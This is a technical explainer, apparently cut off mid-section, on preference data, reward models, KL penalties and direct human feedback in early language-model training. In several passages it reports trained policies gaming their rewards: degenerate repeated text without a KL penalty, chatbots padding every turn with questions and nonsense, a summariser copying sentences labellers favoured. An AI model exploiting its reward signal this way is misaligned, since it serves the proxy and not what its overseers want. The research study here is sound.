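# Human preference data and reward models in early language model training: labeller bias and sample efficiency

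## What are preference data and a reward model?

Preference data are records of people's choices between outputs of a machine learning system. A reward model is a neural network trained on these records to predict, as a single score, how people would judge any new output. From about 2017 to 2022, researchers used the two together to train language models to summarise, answer questions and hold conversations. They used people's choices because nobody can write down a formula for a good summary, although most readers can tell a better one from a worse one. The method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) is a book-length introduction.

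Most of the choices came from labellers, people paid to judge a model's outputs. The score reflected their shortcuts and tastes as well as their considered judgement, and the language model then learned from that score.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It generates text by drawing one token at a time from these probabilities. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) started with a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2 that had been trained on web text. Such a model continues a text plausibly but may not perform a task. Given an article, for example, it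 may write more of the article instead of summarizing it.

Supervised fine-tuning continues the same kind of training on a smaller set of worked examples, such as articles paired with summaries, which the model learns to imitate. Someone has to write the examples first, and the training never uses the model's own attempts.

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own outputs. The model is called a policy, which is a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs given a prompt. Each output receives a score, called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. One output with its reward is an episode. Ziegler and colleagues ran two million episodes for each policy, far more than labellers could have read, so a reward model supplied the scores.

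### From a choice to a score

Preference data is a set of comparisons between a language model's outputs. For example, a labeller at Scale AI, the company that supplied Ziegler and colleagues with judgements, would read a Reddit post and four summaries of it written by the model, then pick the best summary. Under the written instructions, a good summary is useful, accurately states the important points and makes sense on its own, while a bad one includes information that is not in the post. The post, the four summaries and the number of the chosen summary make up one comparison.

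Ziegler and colleagues first asked labellers for marks from 1 to 10, then switched to asking for a choice between options. Two good labellers would often use the scale differently, and the marks drifted during training as labellers got used to what the changing policy produced. Choices avoid both problems, and showing four options at once lets a labeller compare them all after reading the post once. But choices carry less information than marks. As Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, the winner is only better than the other options shown, and all the options, including the winner, may be wrong.

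To turn choices into scores, researchers borrowed a model that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each output has a hidden strength, its score r, and that people's choices reflect these strengths imperfectly. When a labeller compares outputs A and B,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. It equals one half when the scores are equal and approaches one as A's score rises further above the other. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare it to the Elo ratings of chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Because only the difference matters, adding five points to every score would change no prediction, so Ziegler and colleagues normalized the scores to have a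 mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the starting model's outputs.

The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer. In the standard construction, described by Lambert in *Reward Modeling*, a small linear layer maps the network's internal state at the last token to one number for the prompt and output together. Starting from a language model makes sense because scoring text also requires processing language.

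Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to lower a loss. For each comparison, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's actual choice. If A scores 1 and B scores 0, the model predicts a 73% chance that the labeller picks A. The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the labeller picks A, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if the labeller picks B. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the score gap equals the probability that the model gave to the option the labeller did not choose. Training therefore widens the gap after a choice of A, with a gradient of size 0.27, and narrows it after a choice of B, with a gradient of size 0.73. Because the same parameters score every text, each adjustment also changes the scores of similar outputs that no labeller will ever see.

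Ziegler and colleagues needed a version for four options. If x is the post, c the chosen summary and y stands for each of the four in turn, the loss for one comparison is

loss = −log [ exp(r(x, c)) / Σ exp(r(x, y)) ]

and training minimises its average over the data. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign. Minimising that expression would push the chosen summary's score down.) With a score of 1 for the chosen summary and 0 for each of the others, the predicted chance of the choice is 48% and the loss 0.74, against 1.39 for a model that scores all four alike. With two options the formula turns back into Bradley and Terry's.

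Some later projects collected whole rankings instead. For InstructGPT, the instruction-following model that OpenAI described in 2022, labellers ranked between four and nine outputs per prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. Lambert recounts that the reward model overfitted when the team shuffled these heavily overlapping pairs into the data as if they were independent, so the team put all the pairs from one prompt into a single training step.

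### From a score to a changed policy

Once the reward model exists, reinforcement learning can begin. The policy produces a summary y of post x, and the reward model gives it the score r(x, y). Ziegler and colleagues did not hand that score straight to the learning algorithm. They used

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

where π(y|x) is the probability of the output under the current policy, ρ(y|x) its probability under the starting model, and β a weight that the researchers choose. The deduction is the KL penalty. It takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, because its average over the policy's own outputs is β times that divergence. Say a summary scores 2, the policy has become 20 times as likely to produce it as the starting model was, and β is 0.1. The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, the penalty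 is 0.3, and the summary earns 1.7.

The algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then updates the policy in small steps to make outputs with a high R more probable. The labeller's single choice changed the reward model's parameters, and therefore the scores of many other summaries, and those scores changed the policy's probabilities.

A reward model is only reliable for text like the text labellers compared, and the penalty keeps the policy's output close to that kind of text. It also keeps the output sensible. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy to continue stories cheerfully, with an automatic sentiment classifier as the reward and no penalty, it produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly". In their experiments with human judgements of style, labellers looked at mood or vividness, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent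 and on topic.

There is an exact answer to the question of which policy earns the highest average R. It is the one with

π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

The formula multiplies the starting model's probability for each output by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. This target policy has the highest average penalised reward because, for any policy, that average equals a constant minus β times the policy's divergence from the target, and the divergence is zero only when the two are identical. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as updating beliefs, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

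The best policy depends heavily on β. Suppose the starting model produces two outputs equally often, and their scores are 1 and 0. The best policy produces the first 2.7 times as often as the second at β = 1, and about 22,000 times as often at β = 0.1. A small β therefore puts nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring outputs, so errors in the top scores do more damage, while a large β leaves the starting model almost unchanged. An output that has zero probability under the starting model stays at zero, whatever its score.

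Actual training only approaches this optimum. On the classifier task, Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap after two million episodes, though longer training closed most of it. They set β at 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. For the style tasks, they varied β during training to keep the divergence near a target, such as 6 nats, meaning a typical output was about 400 times as probable under the policy as under the starting model. Lambert says in *Lecture 10* that later practice went back to a small fixed β, and several 2026 recipes for models that use software tools have no KL penalty.

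A reward model can also improve outputs without changing the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the language model produces n outputs for a prompt and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest. (In a best-of-four comparison, a person chooses.) If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the best of 4 is on average about 1.0 above the mean and the best of 16 about 1.8, so each extra output adds less while the computation needed keeps rising with n. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists OpenAI's question-answering system WebGPT, Anthropic's early assistant and Meta's Llama 2 Chat among the projects that sampled and filtered outputs this way.

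### Offline, batched and online collection

As training changes the policy, its outputs become less like those in the preference data, and the reward model has to score kinds of text that labellers never compared. Collecting comparisons of the newer outputs can fix this, so the timing of collection matters.

Offline collection gathers all the comparisons before training, from the starting model's outputs. Online collection continues as the policy changes. Ziegler and colleagues built an online system that kept at least 1,000 requests waiting with labellers at all times and paused training whenever the labels fell behind schedule. They refitted the reward model 19 times after the first fit. In batched collection, researchers gather comparisons, fit the reward model, freeze it while they train the policy against it, and then start another round with comparisons from the new policy. Ziegler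 and colleagues came to favour batches because their online system was hard to debug and because, by the time anyone spotted a poor labeller, some of that person's choices might already have gone into the reward model.

### Label noise and labeller bias

People disagree about which output is best, even when they try hard. When two of the paper's authors judged the same sets of four outputs, they picked the same winner about 60% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Some of this disagreement is label noise, meaning random errors that average out over many judgements. Suppose A really is better than B and each labeller independently picks A 60% of the time. A majority vote is then right about 65% of the time with three labellers and about 98% with 101. A reward model averages out noise in a similar way when it pools many comparisons of similar texts.

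The Bradley–Terry formula already predicts mixed verdicts when two scores are close. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for mistakes on easy comparisons by assuming a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random. This caps the predicted probability of either choice at 95%, however far apart the scores are.

Labeller bias is a shared tendency to choose outputs for a feature that the researchers did not want rewarded. Suppose again that A is better, but that 60% of labellers pick B because it is longer. A majority of 101 labellers will now be wrong about 98% of the time, and training the reward model on more of these labels only reinforces the mistake. The usual checks do little to reveal the bias, because a reward model that has learned it predicts new choices by the same labellers well, and a bias that everyone shares raises the rate at which labellers agree.

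In summarisation, one such feature is how much of the summary is copied, which is easy to measure. An extractive summary copies text word for word from the source, while an abstractive one puts the content into new words. Researchers can measure where a summary falls between the two by the share of its sentences, or of its short word sequences, that do not appear in the source. Copied sentences are quick to check, and the 2019 summariser probably learned to copy because labellers liked them.

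### The recipe from 2017 to 2022 and its successors

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind applied the method to deep reinforcement learning. They trained policies to control simulated robots and play Atari games, using labellers' comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues applied it to pretrained language models. By 2022, with InstructGPT, the method had taken the form that *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) calls the classic three-step recipe: supervised fine-tuning, then training a reward model, then reinforcement learning.

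*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports that by 2026, reinforcement learning on rewards that a program can verify or a written rubric can grade had become a standard stage of training. Preference training now works alongside it. For example, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a separate "alignment teacher" trained on a blend of data that includes newly collected preference data. The reward model used in this training writes out its reasoning and grades each output against a fixed answer from another model, one criterion at a time.

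## Why not let people reward the model directly?

The obvious alternative to a reward model is to ask people about every output. In direct human reward, the policy writes a summary, a person scores that summary, and the learning algorithm uses the score as the reward. The simplest algorithm for this, REINFORCE, adjusts the policy's parameters θ after each output y by

Δθ = α · (r − b) · ∇ log π(y|x)

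Here r is the person's score, b is the average score so far, α is a small step size, and ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction in which the parameters must move to make y more probable. Subtracting b means that only outputs with above-average scores become more probable. The formula does not require a reward model, and researchers fitted one mainly because the algorithm needs far more scores than people can give.

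### Cost, delay and drifting standards

The score is one number for a whole text, up to 75 tokens long in the summaries of Ziegler and colleagues, and it does not show which words raised or lowered it. The model therefore needs a great many episodes to distinguish good word choices from bad ones. Ziegler and colleagues trained each policy for two million episodes but collected at most 60,000 comparisons for it. If every judgement took a minute, scoring every episode directly would take about 33,000 hours, nearly 17 years of full-time work for one person, while the comparisons would take at most 1,000 hours.

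That assumption somewhat favours the reward model, because choosing among four summaries takes longer than scoring one. If a comparison took three minutes, the reward model would need 3,000 hours of labelling, and direct reward would need 33,000. The count of 60,000 comparisons also leaves out the test questions that Scale AI used to find reliable labellers, and the work it threw away. But researchers can reuse old comparisons when they train again with different settings. With direct reward, they would need another two million scores.

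Having people score every output would also slow training. A reward model scores a batch of outputs in seconds. Ziegler and colleagues updated their summarisation policies in batches of 512 outputs, with about 3,900 batches in a run. If 50 labellers worked in parallel and spent a minute on each output, each batch would take ten minutes and the run would last four weeks, day and night.

People's standards also shift while they wait for the policy to improve. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), participants recruited on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, trained a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing green squares. They rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50, but the dog was following a fixed script. On the last of three walks, every dog took the same route, which was safe but longer than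 necessary. Participants whose dog had walked straight through the green squares on the first two walks gave the first step of this route an average of +9.8. The average was −18.3 among those whose dog had taken the same safe route each time, and −10.8 among those whose dog had taken the best route. In the REINFORCE formula, such a change in r would look like a change in the quality of the output, a problem that affects comparisons less.

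Finally, a person's score covers only the output they read. The policy generalises a little from that score, since changing the parameters to favour one summary also favours similar ones. But each new summary has no score until somebody reads it, whereas a reward model can score it immediately.

### Early systems that learned from feedback

People were training software with approval and disapproval long before 2017. Cobot, a program that lived in the online chat world LambdaMOO, used its users' reactions as the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning. Its developers ran into trouble because users gave less and less feedback.

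*TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement; Knox and Stone, 2008) instead fitted a model to predict the trainer's signals. A person watches the program act and sends positive or negative signals. After each one, TAMER uses the difference between the actual and predicted signals to correct the model, then takes the action with the highest predicted approval. On the game Tetris, the program cleared an average of more than 50 lines by its third game, reaching that level an order of magnitude faster than the best programs that learned without a human trainer. For a later round of experiments, Knox and Stone told their trainers to expect about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes of training.

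TAMER therefore already had a simple reward model. In the experiments in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), it was a linear function of hand-chosen features. TAMER also considered only the trainer's next signal when choosing an action. Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects before approving it, so the program need not work them out. They suspected that trainers would raise their standards as the program improved, and chose learning methods that could follow a "moving target".

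MacGlashan and colleagues, having confirmed the suspicion with their dog, designed an algorithm that makes use of it. They called it COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. If people praise an action for being better than what the learner usually does, then their feedback already contains the subtraction r − b. COACH puts the person's signal in that place in the formula and updates the policy directly, with no model of the trainer. The quantity it takes the signal to represent is the advantage,

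A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q(s, a) is the total future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the total to expect from the policy's usual behaviour there. As the policy comes to choose a good action every time, the advantage of that action falls to zero, and a trainer who stops praising it does no harm.

The team tried COACH on a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose one of five movements about 30 times a second, and one of the researchers trained it with a game controller whose buttons gave feedback of +1, +4 or −1. It learned five behaviours, such as following a ball or shuttling between two objects, in less than two minutes each. Two minutes is about 3,600 decisions, so the trainer could not have judged them one by one. COACH spreads each signal over the preceding decisions, giving older ones less weight.

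TAMER learned three of the five behaviours on the same robot and failed at the two that built on earlier lessons. The researchers traced the failure to TAMER's fitted model. In one demonstration, they rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near the ball, and later rewarded it only once for the same thing. TAMER treated the smaller total as a correction and lowered its prediction, so the robot drove off. Under COACH, any positive signal makes the action more probable. This supports using direct reward when feedback drifts, although the experiment used one trainer, who had helped design COACH, and image features that the team built by hand.

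*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) found that COACH can behave sub-optimally under three kinds of feedback, including the advantage feedback that motivated it. The paper proposed a variant and proved that the variant converges under each kind. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to neural networks that learned from raw pixels in Minecraft. But the learner still improved only while somebody was watching. Christiano and colleagues considered that infeasible for Atari games, where learning a good policy takes thousands of hours of play.

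### Feedback on language

The first attempts with language had a different problem, which was getting informative feedback at all. For *Dialogue Learning with Human-in-the-Loop* (2016), Li, Miller and colleagues at Facebook built a program that answered questions about films by picking from a list of candidates. They trained it on 1,000 questions with known answers, had it answer 10,000 more, and asked people on Mechanical Turk to reply to each answer as a teacher would. The program then learned to predict these replies. To predict whether a teacher would write "that's right" or name a different film, it needed some representation of which answer was correct.

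With the first 1,000 questions alone, the program answered 33% of test questions correctly. Adding the teachers' replies raised this to 43%. Giving a numerical reward for every correct answer raised it to only 38% without the replies, and to 44% with them. The rewards came from the known answers, so the experiment did not test scores given by people. It does suggest that scoring is a poor use of a person's time, because a written reply can contain the right answer. Li and colleagues also found in simulation that updating the program after large batches worked about as well as updating it continuously, provided they balanced positive and negative replies.

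*Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) reports a case where scores were plentiful. Shoppers on eBay had given 148,000 star ratings to Spanish machine translations of about 69,000 English product titles. The team trained a translation model to make the highly rated translations more probable, then measured it by BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation's word sequences match those of a reference translation. The model scored 28.2, slightly below its score of 28.4 before training. It also scored 28.2 when the team trained it with the ratings assigned to translations at random.

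The ratings evidently carried almost no information about translation quality. Half the titles had a full five stars. When three bilingual labellers re-rated 1,000 of the translations, their average ratings did not correlate with the shoppers' (−0.05), and the three barely agreed with each other. Shoppers may have been rating the photograph, the product or the whole purchase. A reward model can apply the information in human judgements to more outputs but cannot add information they lack, and fitting one to the stars did not help. Its predictions correlated with the ratings at only 0.12, and training with it left BLEU at 28.4.

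A model trained to imitate the five-star translations reached a BLEU score of 34.4, but imitating a random selection of the same size gave 34.2, so nearly all of the gain came from practice on product titles. Shoppers' behaviour proved more useful than their ratings. The team took titles that people had clicked on after a search and rewarded the model for using the search words. BLEU rose only to 34.5, but a measure of how well the translated titles matched the search words rose to 68%, compared with 46% for the original model and 63% for imitation alone.

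For *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues put more than 40 chatbots on a website and collected 14,232 exchanges. Users could vote individual replies up or down but seldom did, so the researchers computed rewards from what users wrote, using signs such as positive sentiment, the length of the conversation, and the number of times "ha" appeared. They trained new models on the stored exchanges and asked labellers to chat with them and rate them on a seven-point scale. The model trained on votes scored 2.1 for quality and the one trained on users' sentiment scored 2.5, but the margins of error were 0.3 to 0.4, so the two may not differ.

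The policy could still exploit the reward here, even though no reward model had been fitted to users' approval. Part of the reward formula favoured asking questions. Without a KL penalty, the models learned to ask one in every turn and to fill the maximum of 30 tokens, mostly with nonsense. With the penalty, they became cheerful and polite instead, and drew more of the rewarded reactions from users than the starting model had, but labellers did not rate their quality any higher. A formula applied to people's reactions is a stand-in for their judgement, just as a reward model is, and this one was crude.

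### Robots and Atari games

By 2017, direct feedback had worked for simple behaviours that a person could teach in minutes. Christiano and colleagues wanted to use human judgement on tasks that required days of computation with deep reinforcement learning. Their system collected comparisons while the policy trained.

They tested it on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Each has a programmed reward, such as the distance a robot has run or the points in a game. When training with human comparisons, the researchers hid this true reward from the learner and used it only to measure the results. They also trained with simulated comparisons that always favoured the clip with more true reward, and with the true reward itself. Labellers got a one- or two-sentence description of each task and typically took three to five seconds per comparison.

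On the robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward, though progress was less steady. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, the policies did slightly better than with the true reward, probably because the fitted reward gives credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward later, so the policy gets useful feedback sooner. Human comparisons were 50% to 100% as efficient as simulated ones, depending on the task, except for a four-legged robot called Ant, where they were better. The instructions for Ant asked labellers to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this turned out to help training.

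The Atari games were harder. The team collected 5,500 human comparisons for each, with mixed results:

| Game | Result against training on the true reward |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | 3,300 simulated comparisons matched it or came close |
| Seaquest | Simulated comparisons nearly reached it, more slowly |
| Qbert | Simulated comparisons nearly reached it; with human ones the policy never beat the first level |
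| SpaceInvaders, Breakout | Simulated comparisons never reached it, though the policy improved a great deal |
| Enduro | Human comparisons exceeded it |

Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of Qbert were confusing to judge. In Enduro, a racing game, a policy that explores at random rarely overtakes other cars, so it rarely receives any reward. Labellers gave credit for getting closer to the other cars, and the policy learned from that. On most games, human comparisons did about as well as the same number of simulated ones or slightly worse, and often as well as 40% fewer simulated ones. The researchers attributed the difference to mistakes, disagreements between labellers, and the uneven pace at which labels arrived.

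The researchers also used the method to teach behaviours that had no programmed reward, making the comparisons themselves. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reports that its method reduces human interaction by "roughly 3 orders of magnitude". This figure compares the amount of experience the policy trained on with the amount that people judged. It does not come from an experiment with direct reward, which the paper treats as impractical because it would take too much human time. In one example, a policy learned to drive level with other cars in Enduro from 1,300 comparisons and four million frames of play. That is about 3,000 frames per comparison, though each comparison showed the labeller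 many frames. The results with human labels come from a single run per task, while the other results are averages of three or five runs.

The approach was cheap enough to be practical. An Atari run took about a day of computing, which cost $25. Five thousand comparisons took about five hours, which cost $36 at the US minimum wage. A thousand times as many judgements would have cost $36,000 per run. Because the labour cost was already close to the computing cost, Christiano and colleagues saw diminishing returns in reducing the number of labels further. At the same wage, direct reward for Ziegler and colleagues' summaries would cost about $240,000 for each policy.

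### The same judgements with and without a reward model

To separate the effect of the reward model from the effect of having more data, a test must give both methods the same human judgements. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) came close to such a test in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*. The eBay result had left open whether better ratings would have worked, so they collected new ratings under controlled conditions. Sixteen university students with good German and English rated 800 machine translations of sentences from TED talks on a five-point scale. Another 14 saw the same translations in 400 pairs and picked the better one in each.

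The researchers started with a translation model trained on general text, which scored 27.0 BLEU on TED talks. For direct reward, they made each of the 800 translations more probable in proportion to its rating. For the other method, they fitted a reward estimator to the ratings and used its estimates to reward the model for new translations. They repeated both methods with simulated scores, computed by comparing translations with reference translations.

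| Source of the judgements | Used directly | Through a reward estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Students' ratings | 27.5 | 28.1 |
| Students' pairwise choices | not tested | 27.8 |
| Simulated ratings | 27.5 | 28.2 |
| Simulated pairwise choices | not tested | 27.8 |

The estimator roughly doubled the gain from the ratings, from 0.5 points to 1.1. The rows for human and simulated ratings are almost the same, so the students' errors and disagreements had very little effect. The small number of judgements limited both methods.

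Two features of the experiment favoured the estimator. The direct method learned only from the 800 stored translations and never tried new ones, while the estimator scored five new translations of each sentence. Part of the gain may therefore come from exploration rather than from the estimator itself. The two are hard to separate in practice, because exploring without a reward model requires people to judge each new attempt. The second advantage is harder to justify. To keep the estimator from memorising its few human ratings, the researchers also trained it on 90,000 translations of other texts with simulated scores, and drew about 80% of its training batches from these. The direct method had none of this extra data. The result is therefore narrower than it appears in the table. It shows that a reward estimator can make more of 800 ratings when it also has a large supply of automatic scores.

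The experiment also measured how much the estimator's errors reduced translation quality. The translation model reached 32.5 BLEU when it received a simulated score for every translation it produced, with no limit on the number, and 28.2 when it received estimates of such scores. The first figure is somewhat generous because the simulated score is closely related to BLEU, so the model was in effect trained on the metric used to test it. Even so, estimating the scores lost most of the improvement that accurate scores could have produced.

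### Ratings against comparisons

The students' ratings were also better training data than their pairwise choices, which seems to contradict Christiano and colleagues, who had chosen comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. In their tests with simulated judgements on the robotics tasks, a reward model trained to predict comparisons worked much better than one trained to predict a clip's total reward, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither was consistently better.

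Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement between students was 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for pairwise choices. Some students rated everything higher than others did, and correcting for each student's average and spread raised agreement on the ratings to 0.28. No such correction exists for choices. When students judged the same item twice, they were more consistent on choices (0.51) than on ratings (0.40), but with so few students the difference was not statistically significant. The students found choosing slightly easier than rating. They struggled most with pairs that were similar or equally bad, and the form gave them no way to record which.

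The reward estimators differed more than the students did. The researchers compared the estimators' scores with the number of edits needed to turn each translation into the reference. The correlation was −0.22 for the estimator fitted to ratings and −0.13 for the one fitted to choices, where a perfect estimator would be near −1. Both correlations are weak, and the researchers suspected that the estimators had overfitted. The estimator fitted to choices also had only 400 distinct examples to learn from, while the one fitted to ratings had 800.

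The two findings are compatible because the conditions differed. A small group of students rated a fixed set of translations made before any training, so their standards had no improving policy to follow, and the researchers could correct for each student's habits. Ziegler and colleagues had a changing workforce of freelancers and a policy that changed as they worked. They gave up on marks from 1 to 10 partly because so many fell on 7 or 8 that a careless labeller could pass the quality checks by guessing. Comparisons are safer when researchers cannot calibrate ratings, but calibrated ratings carry more information.

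### A simulated labeller for language

Ziegler and colleagues ran their own test of how much a reward model loses on language. They used the score from their sentiment classifier, trained on Amazon product reviews, as the true reward. The policy, a smaller version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, had to continue a book excerpt with 24 tokens. A simulated labeller looked at several continuations and always picked the one the classifier scored highest.

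Some policies received the classifier's score for every one of their two million episodes, as if a tireless and perfectly consistent person were rewarding them directly. Others learned from a reward model fitted to the simulated labeller's choices, and with 20,000 to 60,000 choices they did nearly as well. Each choice therefore replaced 33 to 100 scores. This is a much smaller reduction than the thousandfold one on Atari, but the two are hard to compare because the Atari figure counts frames of a game and this one counts whole continuations. Early in training, the reward model sometimes sped up learning, as it had for Christiano and colleagues.

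The result is easier to interpret than the one from translation, since both groups explored freely and differed only in the reward. But the conditions were more favourable than real ones. The simulated labeller never made a mistake or changed its standards, and a neural network could certainly learn its preference, because that preference came from a neural network. People's judgements of which texts were cheerful evidently differed from the classifier's scores. When Ziegler and colleagues trained the larger model on 5,000 human comparisons, labellers preferred its continuations to those of a classifier-trained model 77% of the time.

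### The case for direct reward

All of these savings come from replacing people's judgement with a prediction of it, and the policy learns to raise the prediction. When people reward the policy directly, it can score well only with outputs that a person has read and approved, so if it starts to write nonsense, the next reader will give it a low score. A reward model may not. The eBay data showed this on a small scale. Training against the estimator raised the predicted star rating while BLEU stayed flat, because the estimator overrated translations with serious faults. The gap between 28.2 and 32.5 in the TED experiment measures the same weakness. The case for a reward model is weaker where a task needs few judgements, as with the wheeled robot, or where users supply them for free.

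But direct reward removes only the reward model's prediction errors. MacGlashan and colleagues warn that people's feedback can be exploited when a program treats it as a reward to maximise. For example, a dog that is praised for every step back towards the path can earn more praise by repeatedly leaving it. A summariser that receives one score per summary cannot exploit feedback in this way, but it can still learn whatever its labellers mistakenly approve of, including copied sentences.

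## How many human judgements does a reward model need?

A few thousand comparisons can teach a reward model to recognise cheerful writing. Ziegler and colleagues collected up to 60,000 comparisons of summaries and still could not tell how many were enough. The number needed depends on what the language model learned in pretraining, how subtle the quality being judged is, how noisy the labels are, and how much the compared outputs differ.

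### Why some qualities take fewer comparisons

Pretraining already gives the model some representation of whether a story is happy or sad, because predicting the story's next word requires one. Training the reward model on comparisons is then mostly a matter of finding which existing features labellers respond to. Summary quality is harder to learn. A good summary must be accurate, cover the main points, avoid repetition and read well, and a labeller who sees four flawed summaries has to weigh these qualities against each other. The reward model needs examples of many such trade-offs.

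Noisy labels multiply the number of judgements needed. For a majority vote to be right 95% of the time, seven votes are enough if each labeller picks the better output 80% of the time, but about 65 are needed if that rate is only 60%. Making outputs easier to judge reduces the noise. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a question-answering system to support its answers with quotes from web pages. Labellers could then check claims against their sources instead of researching them independently, which improved agreement between labellers.

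Label noise does not explain why summaries needed far more labels than style. When two of Ziegler and colleagues' labellers judged the same four outputs, they picked the same winner 46% of the time for Reddit summaries and 38% of the time for cheerfulness, a style task, so the cheerfulness labels were noisier.

The compared outputs can be too different as well as too similar. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment of deep learning theory, warns that obviously bad rejected responses may teach only coarse preferences about format or refusals, while very similar pairs make labels noisy and expensive. The Bradley–Terry formula shows where the balance lies. Suppose the score is a single feature of the text multiplied by an unknown weight w, and two outputs differ in that feature by d. The statistical information that one choice carries about w is

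I = p(1 − p) · d²

where p is the probability that the labeller picks the output with more of the feature. If w is 1, a difference of 0.1 gives 0.0025, because the choice is almost a coin toss. A difference of 2 gives 0.42, about 170 times as much. A difference of 6 gives only 0.09, because the choice was nearly certain in advance. The most informative pairs are those where labellers pick the better output about 92% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues' pairs tended to be too similar, since the outputs often came from the same policy.

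### Style against summaries

In the style tasks, labellers picked the most "positive and happy" or the most "vividly descriptive" continuation of a book excerpt. The researchers trained policies on different numbers of comparisons, then tested them against each other on 1,024 excerpts, with three labellers voting on each.

A policy trained on 5,000 comparisons beat the starting model on 88% of excerpts for cheerfulness and 86% for descriptiveness. Against a policy trained on 20,000 comparisons, it won 48% and 47% of the time, respectively. With 1,024 excerpts, sampling error can shift these figures by about three percentage points either way, so the extra 15,000 labels made little or no difference. Results got worse only below 5,000 comparisons, and for cheerfulness even 2,500 gave good results.

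Training with the simulated labeller took 20,000 to 60,000 choices on a similar task, but that was the number needed to bring the policy close to one trained on exact scores. Here, labellers only had to like the policy's output about as often as that of a policy trained on more data.

For summaries, the researchers trained policies on 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 labels. The table gives the share of texts on which labellers preferred the 60,000-label policy.

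| Opponent | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000-label policy | 40% | 62% |
| 15,000-label policy | 79% | 47% |

On Reddit posts, the policy with the most labels easily beat the one with the fewest but lost to the one in between. On news articles, it lost to the one with the fewest but beat the one in between. ROUGE automatically measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. As labels increased, the average ROUGE score rose from 10.1 to 11.0 to 11.2 on Reddit posts, but on news it fell from 29.6 to 27.0 and then rose to 28.7. The paper reports "significant returns to data volume" on both datasets, but its news scores do not support this.

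Each setting had only one training run, which makes the 40% result hard to interpret. The result is more than six standard errors from an even split, so the choice of test posts is very unlikely to explain it, and labellers did prefer that particular 30,000-label policy. But reinforcement learning involves chance, so runs with the same settings can produce different policies. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs differing only in their random seed sometimes moved quite different distances from the starting model. Collection was also online, so each policy learned from labels on its own outputs. The 40% could therefore reflect either an unlucky 60,000-label run or a real lack of benefit from more data.

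Telling these apart would take several runs at each size, with new human labels for each, which the researchers considered expensive. They left error bars off their graphs of the style results because they could not estimate the variation between runs, which they thought was the largest source of error. The style finding is more believable than the summary findings, since policies trained on 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 comparisons did about equally well on both style tasks. More labels would not have stopped the summariser from copying if labellers preferred copying.

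### What each doubling adds

A reward model's accuracy is easier to study because measuring it requires no reinforcement learning. Accuracy here means the share of new comparisons in which the model gives the higher score to the output the labeller chose. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. Nakano and colleagues ran a similar test on answers to questions.

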